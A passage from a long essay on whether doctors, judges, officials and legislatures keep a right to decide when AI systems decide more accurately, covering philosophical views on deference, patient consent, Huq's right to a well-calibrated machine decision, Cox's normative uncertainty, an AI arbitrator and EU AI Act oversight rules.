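- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
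- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

### A doctor who disagrees with a better system

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, describes a realistic case for testing these views. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Suppose the tool has a better record than the doctor on such scans.

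On Zagzebski's view, the doctor should set her own impression aside and believe that the lump is suspicious. Lange's rule gives the same result unless one of his exceptions applies. Her impression alone does not meet any of them, because she is less reliable than the tool and looked at the same image. She would need further evidence, such as an older scan showing that the lump has not changed in eight years, or the knowledge that nobody has tested the tool on cysts of this kind.

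Zagzebski's followers could accept those exceptions too. If an authority's judgement replaces only the reasons it was supposed to consider, a scan it never received still counts as a reason. The two views therefore differ less in practice than in definition, and both allow useful overrides. In the earlier example, suppose the doctor knows a relevant fact the system lacks in one disagreement out of ten, and she is right in 80% of those cases. If she overrides the system only in those cases, her accuracy rises from 90% to about 92%.

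Lange and Zagzebski disagree about whether the doctor's own reading of the image should count. In the Agarwal experiment, combining the radiologists' readings with the AI's by formula improved accuracy, but radiologists who combined them on their own did not become more accurate. Lange is right that a less accurate reading can contain information, but Zagzebski's approach is probably safer for a doctor who has no reliable way to weigh that reading.

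Lange argues that his account gives people a role on grounds of knowledge alone, since somebody has to notice when an exception applies. But this doesn't have to be a doctor's job. Software can easily check whether a patient is younger than anyone in the studies that tested it. Recurring errors usually show up only across many patients, so the hospital is better placed to find them than a single doctor.

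The first exception is very important for general-purpose chatbots. SAN cites a *Nature Medicine* study in which ChatGPT underestimated how serious a patient's condition was in 52% of cases. A chatbot that diagnoses well from complete records may still be a poor guide to whether someone should go to hospital tonight. Lange thinks that few current systems meet his conditions for deference and that narrow medical imaging tools come closest.

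### Why the facts do not settle what to do

People who accept a diagnosis still have to decide what to do about it, as with early prostate cancer. ProtecT, a British trial, randomly assigned 1,643 men with cancer confined to the prostate to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, which means regular tests and treatment if the cancer progresses. Hamdy and colleagues reported in 2023 that after 15 years about 3% of the men had died of prostate cancer, with little difference between the groups. But the cancer had spread in 9.4% of the men assigned to monitoring, compared with 4.7% of those assigned to surgery.

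Surgery can also cause lasting harm. Between 7 and 12 years after joining the trial, 18% to 24% of the men in the surgery group used pads for leaking urine, compared with 9% to 11% in the monitoring group. For every hundred men, choosing surgery prevents the cancer from spreading in about five and causes long-term leakage in about ten.

If these were the only effects, surgery would be the better choice for a man who thinks a spreading cancer is more than twice as bad as leakage, and monitoring would be better for one who doesn't. Two men with identical cancers could understand these figures perfectly and choose differently without either making a mistake. A better AI system could estimate each man's risks more accurately, but it could not determine how much he ought to mind them.

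In Raz's theory, an authority is legitimate only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather have a correct diagnosis than one they worked out unaided. But many would want to decide for themselves whether to have an operation that could change their daily life, even if someone else could predict which choice they would be happier with.

### Contextual information

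Doctors are sometimes justified in overriding a system because they know something it was not given, but this is a weak basis for a general right to decide. The patient often has the most important information, for example that he stopped taking his tablets because they made him dizzy, and the doctor knows it only because she asked.

A machine can also ask questions. MAI-DxO gathers information step by step. According to Advisory Board, a study found that Google's medical chatbot AMIE was "significantly better" than physicians at drawing out patients' complaints and taking their history. Doctors still have an advantage when the useful clue is how a patient walks or avoids a question, but cameras and microphones may reduce that advantage.

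A person who knows a relevant fact has a good claim to have it considered, but not necessarily to make the decision. A nurse who sees that the electrodes were in the wrong place should be able to stop anyone from using the recording, but she need not choose the treatment.

### The patient's authorisation

A competent adult can generally refuse treatment, even if every expert recommends it. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would save a patient's life is not allowed to perform it against the patient's will. The surgeon's authority to operate therefore depends on the patient's permission as well as on skill, and the patient can withdraw permission at any time before the operation.

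This ground clearly supports giving the patient the final say. A patient who says "you decide, doctor" gives the doctor the final say for a while, but only over the matters they have discussed. The doctor can also refuse a treatment she thinks would do more harm than good, since permission to treat does not oblige her to provide it.

Patients can authorise machines too. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear an insulin pump whose software adjusts the dose throughout the day without anyone approving each change. They know the software does this, and they can switch it off. So the need for authorisation doesn't by itself favour a human decision-maker.

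A patient can meaningfully authorise an AI system only if she knows that it will decide, has some idea of how reliable it is, and can choose something else. When the system relies on a pattern nobody can see, she should also know that no doctor will be able to confirm the finding from the image. Some uses of AI fail to meet these conditions. Under autonomous triage in breast screening, for example, a woman may not learn that software alone closed her case, or have any way to ask for a human reading.

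Authorisation also gives no guidance when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. Doctors then act in the patient's interests under existing legal and hospital rules. Those rules could in principle give part of the decision to a machine.

### Weighing values

In October 2026, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman, who had worked on the o1 study, published a defence of the doctor's role in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their argument. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. But they argue that choosing tests, treatment and follow-up has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines and trials also reflect the people researchers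 studied, and many patients have other illnesses or different circumstances or goals.

Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that o1 scored 89% on treatment plans in the Boston study, compared with 34% for doctors. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026) describes two other systems, AMIE and MIRA, that performed at least as well as physicians at several stages of care, from diagnosis to treatment decisions. These systems evidently know a lot about treatment, but a percentage score requires someone to decide in advance what a good plan contains. That makes sense for choosing a safe antibiotic, but a score cannot show whether a man with early prostate cancer should accept a higher risk of leakage.

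Parsons and Rodman's argument supports the patient's authority to decide more directly than the doctor's. If the right choice depends on which outcomes a patient minds most, the patient is normally the best judge. A doctor can help by describing what life with each outcome is like and noticing when a patient has misunderstood the odds. But doctors have preferences too, and a surgeon may sincerely believe that most people would want surgery.

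A machine could similarly help a patient by asking them to compare outcomes, pointing out inconsistent answers and showing which treatment fits them best. But a system that only recommends surgery has already weighed the outcomes by someone's priorities, perhaps those of the doctors whose decisions it learned from. A patient cannot object to those priorities without knowing what they are.

The patient's authority over values has limits. A patient who wants the last intensive care bed cannot decide alone whether someone else should go without it. That decision belongs to the hospital or the public, whose right to make it needs a separate justification.

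### Care

Patients often want a doctor who is concerned about them as well as competent. Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician who expects to see a patient again will consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things go badly. That relationship can improve decisions, because a patient who trusts a doctor may admit to drinking heavily or come back sooner when a treatment fails.

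But a person can provide care without having the final say. A nurse may comfort a frightened patient all night and have no authority over the treatment. If software made the diagnosis, a doctor could still break the news and stay with the patient while they took it in. She might have more time for this if she no longer had to read every scan.

Whether a machine could provide care depends on what care involves. The Susskinds mention systems that are said to distinguish real from faked pain better than people can, and a chatbot can write a kind reply at any hour. That may satisfy a patient who wants comfort or good advice, but one who wants to matter to somebody would still need a person. That need is a strong reason to keep people in medicine, but a weak reason to let them overrule a machine's more accurate diagnosis.

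### Answerability

Parsons and Rodman base their case mainly on accountability, which they describe as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision. They think an accountable clinician weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

Their argument rests partly on what patients deserve and partly on the claim that people decide better when they have something at stake. Evidence for that claim is mixed, since the threat of public correction made tennis umpires more accurate but also pushed them towards less embarrassing mistakes.

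The other claim is that a patient harmed by a decision deserves to hear the reasons for it from someone who bears the consequences. A machine cannot bear consequences in the usual sense, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay compensation. Machines are further from meeting this requirement than any of the other grounds for professional authority.

Responsibility is not always a reason to give the doctor the final say. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. The endocrinologist in their example risks causing unnecessary treatment if she accepts the AI tool's flag. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right. She had no part in designing the tool and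 perhaps none in choosing it.

Each party should instead be responsible for what it controls, as Elish's work on misplaced blame suggests. The doctor should answer for her advice about the biopsy, the hospital for relying on the system, and the manufacturer for how it works. The hospital and the manufacturer can also prevent the same mistake with the next patient.

Parsons and Rodman partly anticipate this objection by saying that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. Their argument therefore cannot justify giving doctors the final say over findings they cannot assess, even if they are willing to take the blame.

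The American Medical Association has listed five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians, according to Medical Economics' *What physicians need to know about the AMA's new AI framework* (2026). The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in preserving their role. The American College of Physicians wants transparency and disclosure duties to grow with the clinical risk, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). It also wants patients to join the teams that make decisions about fairness and oversight.

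### Experts who explain decisions they did not make

Many professionals outside medicine have already lost the final say but still have to face the client. In *Let Me Explain* (*Journal of Management Studies*, 2025), Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić observed and interviewed three such groups over several years: loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. Management had given AI tools decisions these groups had previously made. None of the groups could easily overrule the tools, and all found the outputs hard to understand.

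The loan consultants once adjusted loans to each customer's circumstances. After 2017, they typed in the customer's details and clicked a button marked "make a decision". When the system refused a loan, it gave them a page of reasons, which sometimes made no sense to them. Many turned the screen away and gave their own explanation, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. One customer was surprised to hear about his credit history because he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted. Customers seldom argued and often decided to try another bank, so the consultants rarely learned that their explanations had failed. By 2025, managers worried that customers would see no reason to visit a branch.

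The seed sorters also hid the machine's role at first. They had judged seeds by sight and touch, and when the machine rejected a batch, they blamed the seeds' colour or size without knowing whether this was the real reason. But they worked with the same supply chain managers every week, and the managers complained that such answers did not help them decide where to send the seed. The sorters then studied the machine's images and ran small projects to find out which features were associated with poor growth in the field. The managers came to rely on the sorters more than before, even though the machine still made every selection.

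The recruiters started from a weaker position, because senior managers had never had much respect for their judgement. They welcomed the AI scores as objective evidence and showed them openly. When managers asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, the recruiters worked with developers on a clearer report that compared candidates with current employees and suggested interview questions. Managers then accepted more of their advice. Mayer and colleagues suspect this success may not last, because the recruiters made their own contribution look like part of the software.

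The study suggests that experts can keep their influence after losing the power to decide, provided they meet the same clients often enough to learn what those clients need. But it uses "authority" to mean that clients accept what an expert tells them, and clients can accept things that are false. The seed sorters had begun to test their explanations against how the plants grew. The recruiters' reports looked more convincing, but the study did not measure whether the chosen candidates performed better at work.

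The loan consultants' explanations were the most troubling, because customers may have acted on them. One customer told his consultant, "I guess you know best." If the system had refused him because of a mistake in his recorded income, an invented explanation about his credit history would have kept him from finding and correcting the mistake.

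## What entitles a judge, an official or a legislature to decide if a machine would decide better?

Judges, officials and legislatures usually don't have permission from the people they decide about, so they need another justification for their authority. A doctor's authority depends largely on the patient's permission, and a borrower who dislikes a bank's decision can try another bank. But nobody can decline a prison sentence, and few people can realistically leave a country because they object to its benefit rules. The state can also enforce public decisions, which bind even those who voted against them.

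Accuracy alone doesn't entitle anyone to decide. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) mentions Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning tool to locate its defective water pipes. The tool was highly effective, but the city dropped it in 2018 under community pressure, and the people who then chose where to look found defective pipes far less often. That looks like a bad decision, but the city government may still have been entitled to make it.

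### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them the right to govern. He replies to anyone who claims power on that basis, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund argues that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. If university graduates claimed the right to rule, others could reasonably suspect that graduates share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. Majority voting doesn't require anyone to accept that their neighbour is wiser. Tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally, but Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to produce better decisions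 than chance.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to a machine with a measured record. Anyone can count the defective pipes, so it is hard to reasonably deny that Flint's tool was better at finding them. But the count can't show whether the city should start with the houses most likely to have defective pipes, start with those where young children live, or dig at every house so that nobody is left wondering. Estlund's argument is therefore weak against letting a machine make predictions, but much stronger against letting it choose the city's goals.

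Jason Brennan, who defends rule by the competent in *Against Democracy* (2016), grants that knowledge alone gives nobody the right to rule, but he argues that people have a right not to be subjected to incompetent decisions. If a jury convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence, it wrongs him, even if he is guilty and the court selected the jurors fairly. Brennan thinks voters hold the same kind of power over others and should meet a similar standard.

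His argument also applies to judges. In the bail research, most judges who overrode an algorithm did no better than if they had chosen cases at random, so a defendant jailed by such an override could fairly complain. But evidence that a judge is bad at predicting who will return to court doesn't show who should take over. Someone would still have to choose the algorithm, decide which mistakes matter most, and withdraw it if it failed. The company that built it has no obvious right to make those choices.

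### The case for a better decision

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference abstract, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed giving a human reviewer final authority over important automated decisions. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds this puzzling because the demand for a human grows with the stakes, despite significant evidence that AI works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

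Huq gives the most thorough argument against such a right. He has in mind decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have plenty of past data, such as benefit claims and predictions about bail. He excludes most trials. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People choose the data and the goal of every such system, so a right to a human decision has to mean a right to have a person decide after the machine has classified someone.
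2. That right needs a justification, such as greater accuracy, a chance to be heard, respect for dignity or the giving of reasons.
3. On each of these, human officials often do no better than a machine, and sometimes do worse.
4. If a machine works badly, fixing it helps everyone it classifies, whereas reviewing one case helps one person.
5. The state therefore owes people a good decision, whether or not a human makes it.

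Huq calls this a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which should also respect due process, privacy and equality. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) and describes it as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. On accuracy, Huq points to American federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court let judges depart from them in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. On dignity, he argues that having a powerful stranger hurriedly examine your failings can be humiliating, and that an impersonal machine may be easier to face. On reasons, he observes that governments often act without giving reasons.

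Coglianese adds that many people like automated procedures. He says customers who use eBay's automated tool for resolving disputes are more inclined to return than customers who never have a dispute. That shows such procedures can be popular, but an unhappy eBay customer can shop elsewhere.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that we cannot judge a right of appeal by cases like Taylor's alone, because people whom the machine correctly refused will also appeal, and some of them will win.

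Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of the people wrongly refused appeal, and so do 200 of the others. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the appeals correct 24 mistakes and create 40 new ones. Huq is right that human review can increase the total number of errors. But if wrongly refusing a claim does twice as much harm as wrongly paying one, these appeals still do more good than harm. (The numbers are invented.)

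Huq also says that an error is not by itself a wrong, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. The comparison doesn't help him much, because accepting that some mistakes will happen is no reason to keep someone in prison after discovering that they are innocent. Taylor likewise needed someone to correct her record, even if the software was the best available.

### The case for a person

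In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that officials must use their power properly and that ordinary members of the community must be able to tell that they are doing so. Officials therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the person affected. Taylor needed to know which record was wrong, and voters needed to know why a housing programme relied on that software and how often it made mistakes.

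When a system uses a pattern that people can't perceive, an agency can publish the system's error rates but can't fully say what the decisions are based on. Voters then can't easily tell whether the system is relying on something the law forbids, such as race.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapts Estlund's objection to rule by experts into an objection to algocracy, or rule by algorithm. He thinks people must be able to take part in public decisions and understand them, and that complex algorithms can make both harder even as the results improve. Governments could require human review or help people understand the algorithms, but he doubts that such measures will be enough. Human review is even weaker when the reviewers cannot perceive the patterns an algorithm relies on.

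Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that someone sentenced to life in prison or refused cover for life-saving treatment is owed a decision made and communicated by a person who appreciates what it means for a human life. In her view, this would be true even if human experts agreed that the machine's decision was correct. She also thinks handing over such decisions harms the people who should have made them, because they stop exercising their own moral judgement.

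Susienka's argument is a good answer to Huq when the human decision-maker takes the case seriously, but it doesn't support having a hurried official sign whatever the machine produces. She limits the right to a human decision-maker to some high-stakes decisions and wants public debate to settle which ones.

People can also challenge a human decision-maker with facts or arguments that nobody anticipated. Huq replies that this matters less when the law lists the relevant facts in advance. If benefits depend only on income and household size, a claimant gains nothing by raising other matters. But the recorded income may be wrong, and the machine may have no way to detect the error. For decisions to be contestable, someone must therefore have the power to examine new evidence and change the record, even when the rule leaves no room for discretion.

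Voters can remove a legislature that passes bad laws. If a machine decides instead, they can only remove the politicians who adopted it, provided they know what it has been doing. Many judges never face an election and are answerable mainly through published opinions, which lawyers can criticise and higher courts can reverse.

### Good judges may not give their real reasons

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) challenges both sides. She starts from what she calls normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. A judge can know everything that happened in a case and still not know which legal principle should settle it.

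She first considers the claim that people must decide because only they can explain their decisions. Someone who loses a case may want to know what led the judge to the decision, or what justifies it. Usually they want the justification to be the judge's actual reason, because a respectable legal argument could conceal, for instance, that the judge always rules against members of a certain group. A machine's explanation may not match how it reached its decision, because its calculations are too complex to follow. Even if people can identify the features it used, they may not understand why those features should matter.

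Cox argues that conscientious human judges fail this test too. She imagines a runaway self-driving car with nobody inside, heading for a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into it but can only make it turn right, where it hits a cyclist called Primo. Primo sues Turner, and Judge Hugh Mann can't decide between two legal theories. Under one, Turner has a complete defence because she acted to save the public. Under the other, she must compensate Primo because she used him merely as a means of saving others.

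The judge thinks each theory has a 50% chance of being correct. Under either theory, a ruling for the wrong side would be an obvious and equally serious mistake. Since he has no reason to favour either side, he can rationally toss a coin. The coin comes up for Turner, and the judge has to decide whether to disclose the toss in his opinion.

| Ruling | If the complete defence is correct | If Turner must compensate Primo |
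| --- | --- | --- |
| For Primo | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, citing her defence | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner, admitting the coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The theories differ on who should win, but under both, the case has a clear answer and a coin toss should not decide it. If the judge admitted the toss in his opinion, the opinion would therefore be wrong under either theory. A judge trying to do the right thing will leave it out, so his published reasons will not match what decided the case.

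Few cases are so evenly balanced, but Cox thinks the problem extends well beyond them. A judge might weigh how likely each theory is to be correct against how bad a mistake would be under each. Disclosing that calculation would often defeat its purpose in the same way. Her argument applies even to fair and honest judges. If they can't give explanations that fully match their reasoning, a machine's failure to give one is no reason to prefer a judge.

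The argument works only if a candid ruling is worse under every theory the judge takes seriously. Some lawyers may believe that judges should always be open about their doubts, and on that view the third ruling might not be wrong. Cox accepts that judges sometimes admit uncertainty, but says that doing so has drawbacks.

Judge Mann also differs from a machine that uses a hidden pattern because he understands the argument he publishes and thinks it may well be correct. Primo's lawyers can attack that argument on appeal without knowing about the coin. If a machine rules against Primo because of a pattern nobody can connect to any legal principle, his lawyers have nothing to attack unless the machine also writes a legal opinion, which they could dispute as they would a judge's. So although Cox's argument shows that we can't demand a perfect match between stated and real reasons, we can still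 demand an argument that the losing side can test.

### What if nobody knows what "better" means?

Cox then turns to Huq and Coglianese, arguing that a right to a better decision is little comfort if we don't know what would make a decision better. Engineers usually have to give a machine an objective before it starts work, but Cox thinks it is a mistake to just pick the most plausible one, even when everyone involved agrees on the choice.

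She imagines a fully automated judge, Chief Justice Robot, whose designers are 51% confident in a legal theory that allows either side to win and 49% confident in one that requires a ruling for the plaintiff. If they program only the first theory, the robot might rule for the defendant, with a 49% chance of being wrong, even though a ruling for the plaintiff would be right under both theories.

A second case shows why the seriousness of mistakes matters. The designers are 90% confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake. They give a 10% chance to another theory, on which ruling for the defendant would be a huge one. If we score the minor mistake as 1 and the huge one as 50, the expected seriousness is 0.9 for ruling for the plaintiff and 5 for ruling for the defendant. A robot that follows only the favoured theory will still rule for the defendant.

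The scores are invented, and Cox warns that real legal theories may not share a scale. One theory may treat an error as a matter of degree while another forbids it outright. That makes it hard to solve the problem by programming the robot to do this calculation.

Cox separates normative uncertainty, in which a judge or engineer doesn't know what instruction to give, from the technical difficulty of getting a machine to do what people want. As an example of the technical difficulty, she describes a children's programme in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the rubbish. The children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction.

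Her argument also gives people a new reason to want an individual hearing. Someone may point out a feature of their case that is irrelevant under the favoured theory but vital under another plausible one. A judge who takes both theories seriously can let that feature change the outcome, but a machine built only on the favoured theory cannot.

Many human judges may also stubbornly follow their favourite theory in every case. Cox notes that researchers are working on machines that treat their objectives as uncertain, and she suggests that machines could help judges think through their own uncertainty. She objects to fixing the answer in advance, as designers of machines commonly do today.

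She concludes that we should ask how many cases a single choice ought to cover. An emergency on the road leaves no time for debate, so the designers of self-driving cars have to settle on general rules. In court, much of the purpose may be to work through hard cases individually. She doesn't claim to know the right answer for every kind of decision.

Huq and Coglianese make an exception for fundamental value choices. In 2020, Huq added that machines could not resolve such questions. But Cox points out that machines can now write superficially plausible legal opinions, and that some judges have begun to experiment with such systems. Uncertainty about the right values is therefore a better basis for the exception than technical limits.

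### What a judge, an official and a legislature can still claim

Huq and Coglianese have the better argument when the goal is settled and we can check the answer. If a city has decided to remove as many lead pipes as it can, officials have no good reason to prefer their own guesses to a more accurate prediction. The same applies to a judge estimating whether a defendant will come back to court.

A legislature has the strongest claim to choose the goal. People disagree about how to weigh one family's hardship against the cost to taxpayers, and no record of past accuracy can show who is right. An elected legislature gives each side a vote and can change its mind later. Its choices may still be unwise, and a majority can treat a minority unjustly. But neither a machine programmed with one answer nor the engineers who programmed it have a better claim to settle the question.

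An official's authority comes from the law, so she has little personal right to keep it. If a legislature decides that software should check whether applicants earn less than a fixed limit, a benefits officer can't object merely because that used to be her job. The agency must still be able to explain the system to the public and correct the record of someone like Catherine Taylor.

A judge's claim to decide is strongest when the dispute is about what the law requires. Suppose a claimant loses a benefit for missing an appointment without "good cause" and says she was looking after a sick neighbour. Whether that counts depends partly on what people owe one another. A judge can hear her argument, give reasons she can appeal against, and bear responsibility for the result. Software might be better at detecting forged evidence, but that wouldn't settle whether her excuse was good enough.

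### What people accept

Whether people accept machine decisions is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly by describing hypothetical decisions to participants. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich randomly assigned 572 people to read about decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system alone, or by the two together.

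Participants thought that politicians deciding without AI gave citizens the most say. The researchers found no difference in how participants rated the decision process and its results between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. Participants tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) reports similar caution about algorithms in court. Across two experiments with 1,822 participants, people recognised that an algorithmic judge could be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take a case to one. They trusted the algorithm even less when a case was emotionally complicated.

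Some of this resistance depends on how the procedure works. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found that people considered human judges fairer. The gap narrowed when the parties had a hearing before the AI judge and when its decisions were easier to understand. The preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the parties had been heard. If so, the preference may weaken as people see machines perform well.

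These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which can differ from the right to decide. People may trust a corrupt court because they don't know about the bribes, or distrust a fair one because it rules against their side. An agency could also make its software more popular by adding a friendly explanation that has nothing to do with how the software works. Participants had nothing at stake, so their answers may not predict how they would react to losing their homes or benefits.

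A state that ignores public distrust may find its decisions harder to enforce, even if it has the right to make them. Huq cites research linking being heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though he notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence.

### An AI arbitrator that both sides choose

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The association says it trained the system on more than 1,500 past decisions in construction cases.

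Both parties have to agree to use the system. They submit their documents, and the system summarises their claims so that they can check the summary is accurate. It then assesses the arguments and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and signs the final version.

A state court could use exactly the same software and reviewer, but the decision would rest on different grounds:

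| Ground for accepting the decision | AI arbitrator | State court using the same system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides agreed to it | Yes | No, the defendant has to take part |
| Either side could have insisted on another procedure | Yes, before agreeing | Only if the court offers one |
| A person can change the draft | Yes | Yes, with the same reviewer |
| The public can read the reasons | Usually not | Usually |
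| A higher court can correct legal mistakes | Rarely | Usually |
| Voters can change the system | No | Yes, through the legislature |

The arbitrator's authority comes mainly from the parties' consent. Two building companies that want a quick, cheap answer can reasonably accept some risk of error, and they know that a machine will write the first draft. The award binds only them, so any preference they have for speed over a fuller hearing isn't imposed on anyone else.

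Consent to an AI arbitrator is weaker if one side has little choice. A large contractor could put the arbitrator into every contract it offers, and a small subcontractor that needed the work might sign without wanting it. Both companies would have formally agreed, but the subcontractor would have little more choice than someone who must accept whatever procedure a court uses.

If the arbitrator approves drafts without studying the documents, the human review means less than the signature suggests. The award would set out a legal argument, but the real reason for the decision might be that the draft looked sensible. Cox shows that human judges' explanations can also differ from their real reasons, but Judge Mann had at least considered both arguments before he tossed the coin.

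Nevada has planned something close to the state version, but without the consent. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

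Five minutes is probably too little time to read a hearing transcript and check the analysis against it. Under the plan, the state's employment department would investigate when a referee disagreed. That could help it find faults in the software, but it could also discourage referees from disagreeing, since the plan as described includes no investigation when they sign. The department could reduce this pressure by also investigating a random sample of approved recommendations.

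Nevada could come closer to the kind of legitimacy an arbitrator has by letting each claimant choose between the AI procedure and an ordinary ruling by a referee. The ordinary procedure would have to remain reasonably quick, because a claimant with no income has little choice between an AI-drafted ruling this week and a human one in eight months.

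## Where does the law reserve the final say for a person?

Many laws require a person's involvement when a machine helps make an important decision, but the requirements differ. Some require a capable overseer, and others give the person affected a right to object. Some forbid a machine to make a decision against someone on its own, while a few allow it under certain conditions. The differences are easiest to see in a single hypothetical case.

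Nora applies for income support, which her country pays to anyone whose income is below a fixed limit. Software compares her application with her bank records and gives a 92% probability that she has undeclared income. It relies on a pattern across hundreds of small payments that no official can see, even when reading her bank statements. Tom, the case officer, finds nothing wrong in her papers but refuses the claim because of the score. Neither he nor the software knows that many of the payments come from Nora's sister, who sends money for their mother's medicine.

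### Rules that demand a capable overseer

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples of such systems, lists software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even when a case handler then assesses the claim. The Commission treats a flag as part of the decision because it can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, so Nora's case would be covered.

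Article 14 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its setting. The maker can build them into the system or specify steps for the organisation that uses it.

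The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| What overseers must be able to do | What this means for Tom |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | He can learn how often it is wrong, and for which claimants nobody has tested it |
| Remain aware of automation bias | He knows that he may trust the score too much |
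| Interpret the output correctly | He knows that about 8 in 100 claimants with this score have no undeclared income |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | He can approve Nora's claim despite the score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | He can halt it if, for example, it starts flagging everyone |

Tom could have all these abilities and still be unable to tell whether Nora is one of the eight. Article 14 doesn't require him to see the pattern or to have his own reason for agreeing with the score. It also doesn't clearly require a person to approve each output, which helps explain how Vara can present its monitoring of mammogram software as human oversight.

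The organisation using the system has a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This comes closer to giving Tom real authority. If he had four minutes per claim and had to justify to his manager every flagged claim he approved, Nora's lawyer could argue that he lacked both authority and support. But the Act doesn't specify how much time he should have.

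Much will depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist might ask whether Tom had attended a course and had an override button. An experiment could give officers past claims with known answers and count how many of the software's mistakes they corrected and how many of its correct outputs they reversed. Green's objection that oversight rules can legitimize faulty algorithms is strong against the checklist but much weaker against the experiment.

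Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This check is useful because people can compare the two faces themselves, although they make mistakes. Having two officials approve Nora's score would not be a similar check, because both would just be deferring to the same software.

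The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or deportation, so the exemption can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm. Article 26 keeps a weaker protection for people whom police identify from recorded material. Police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

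Nora may have to wait years for any of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If Nora's agency already uses the software and doesn't redesign it, the agency might not have to give Tom these powers until then.

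### Rules that give the affected person a right

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

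An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign every decision, or by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with the second arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

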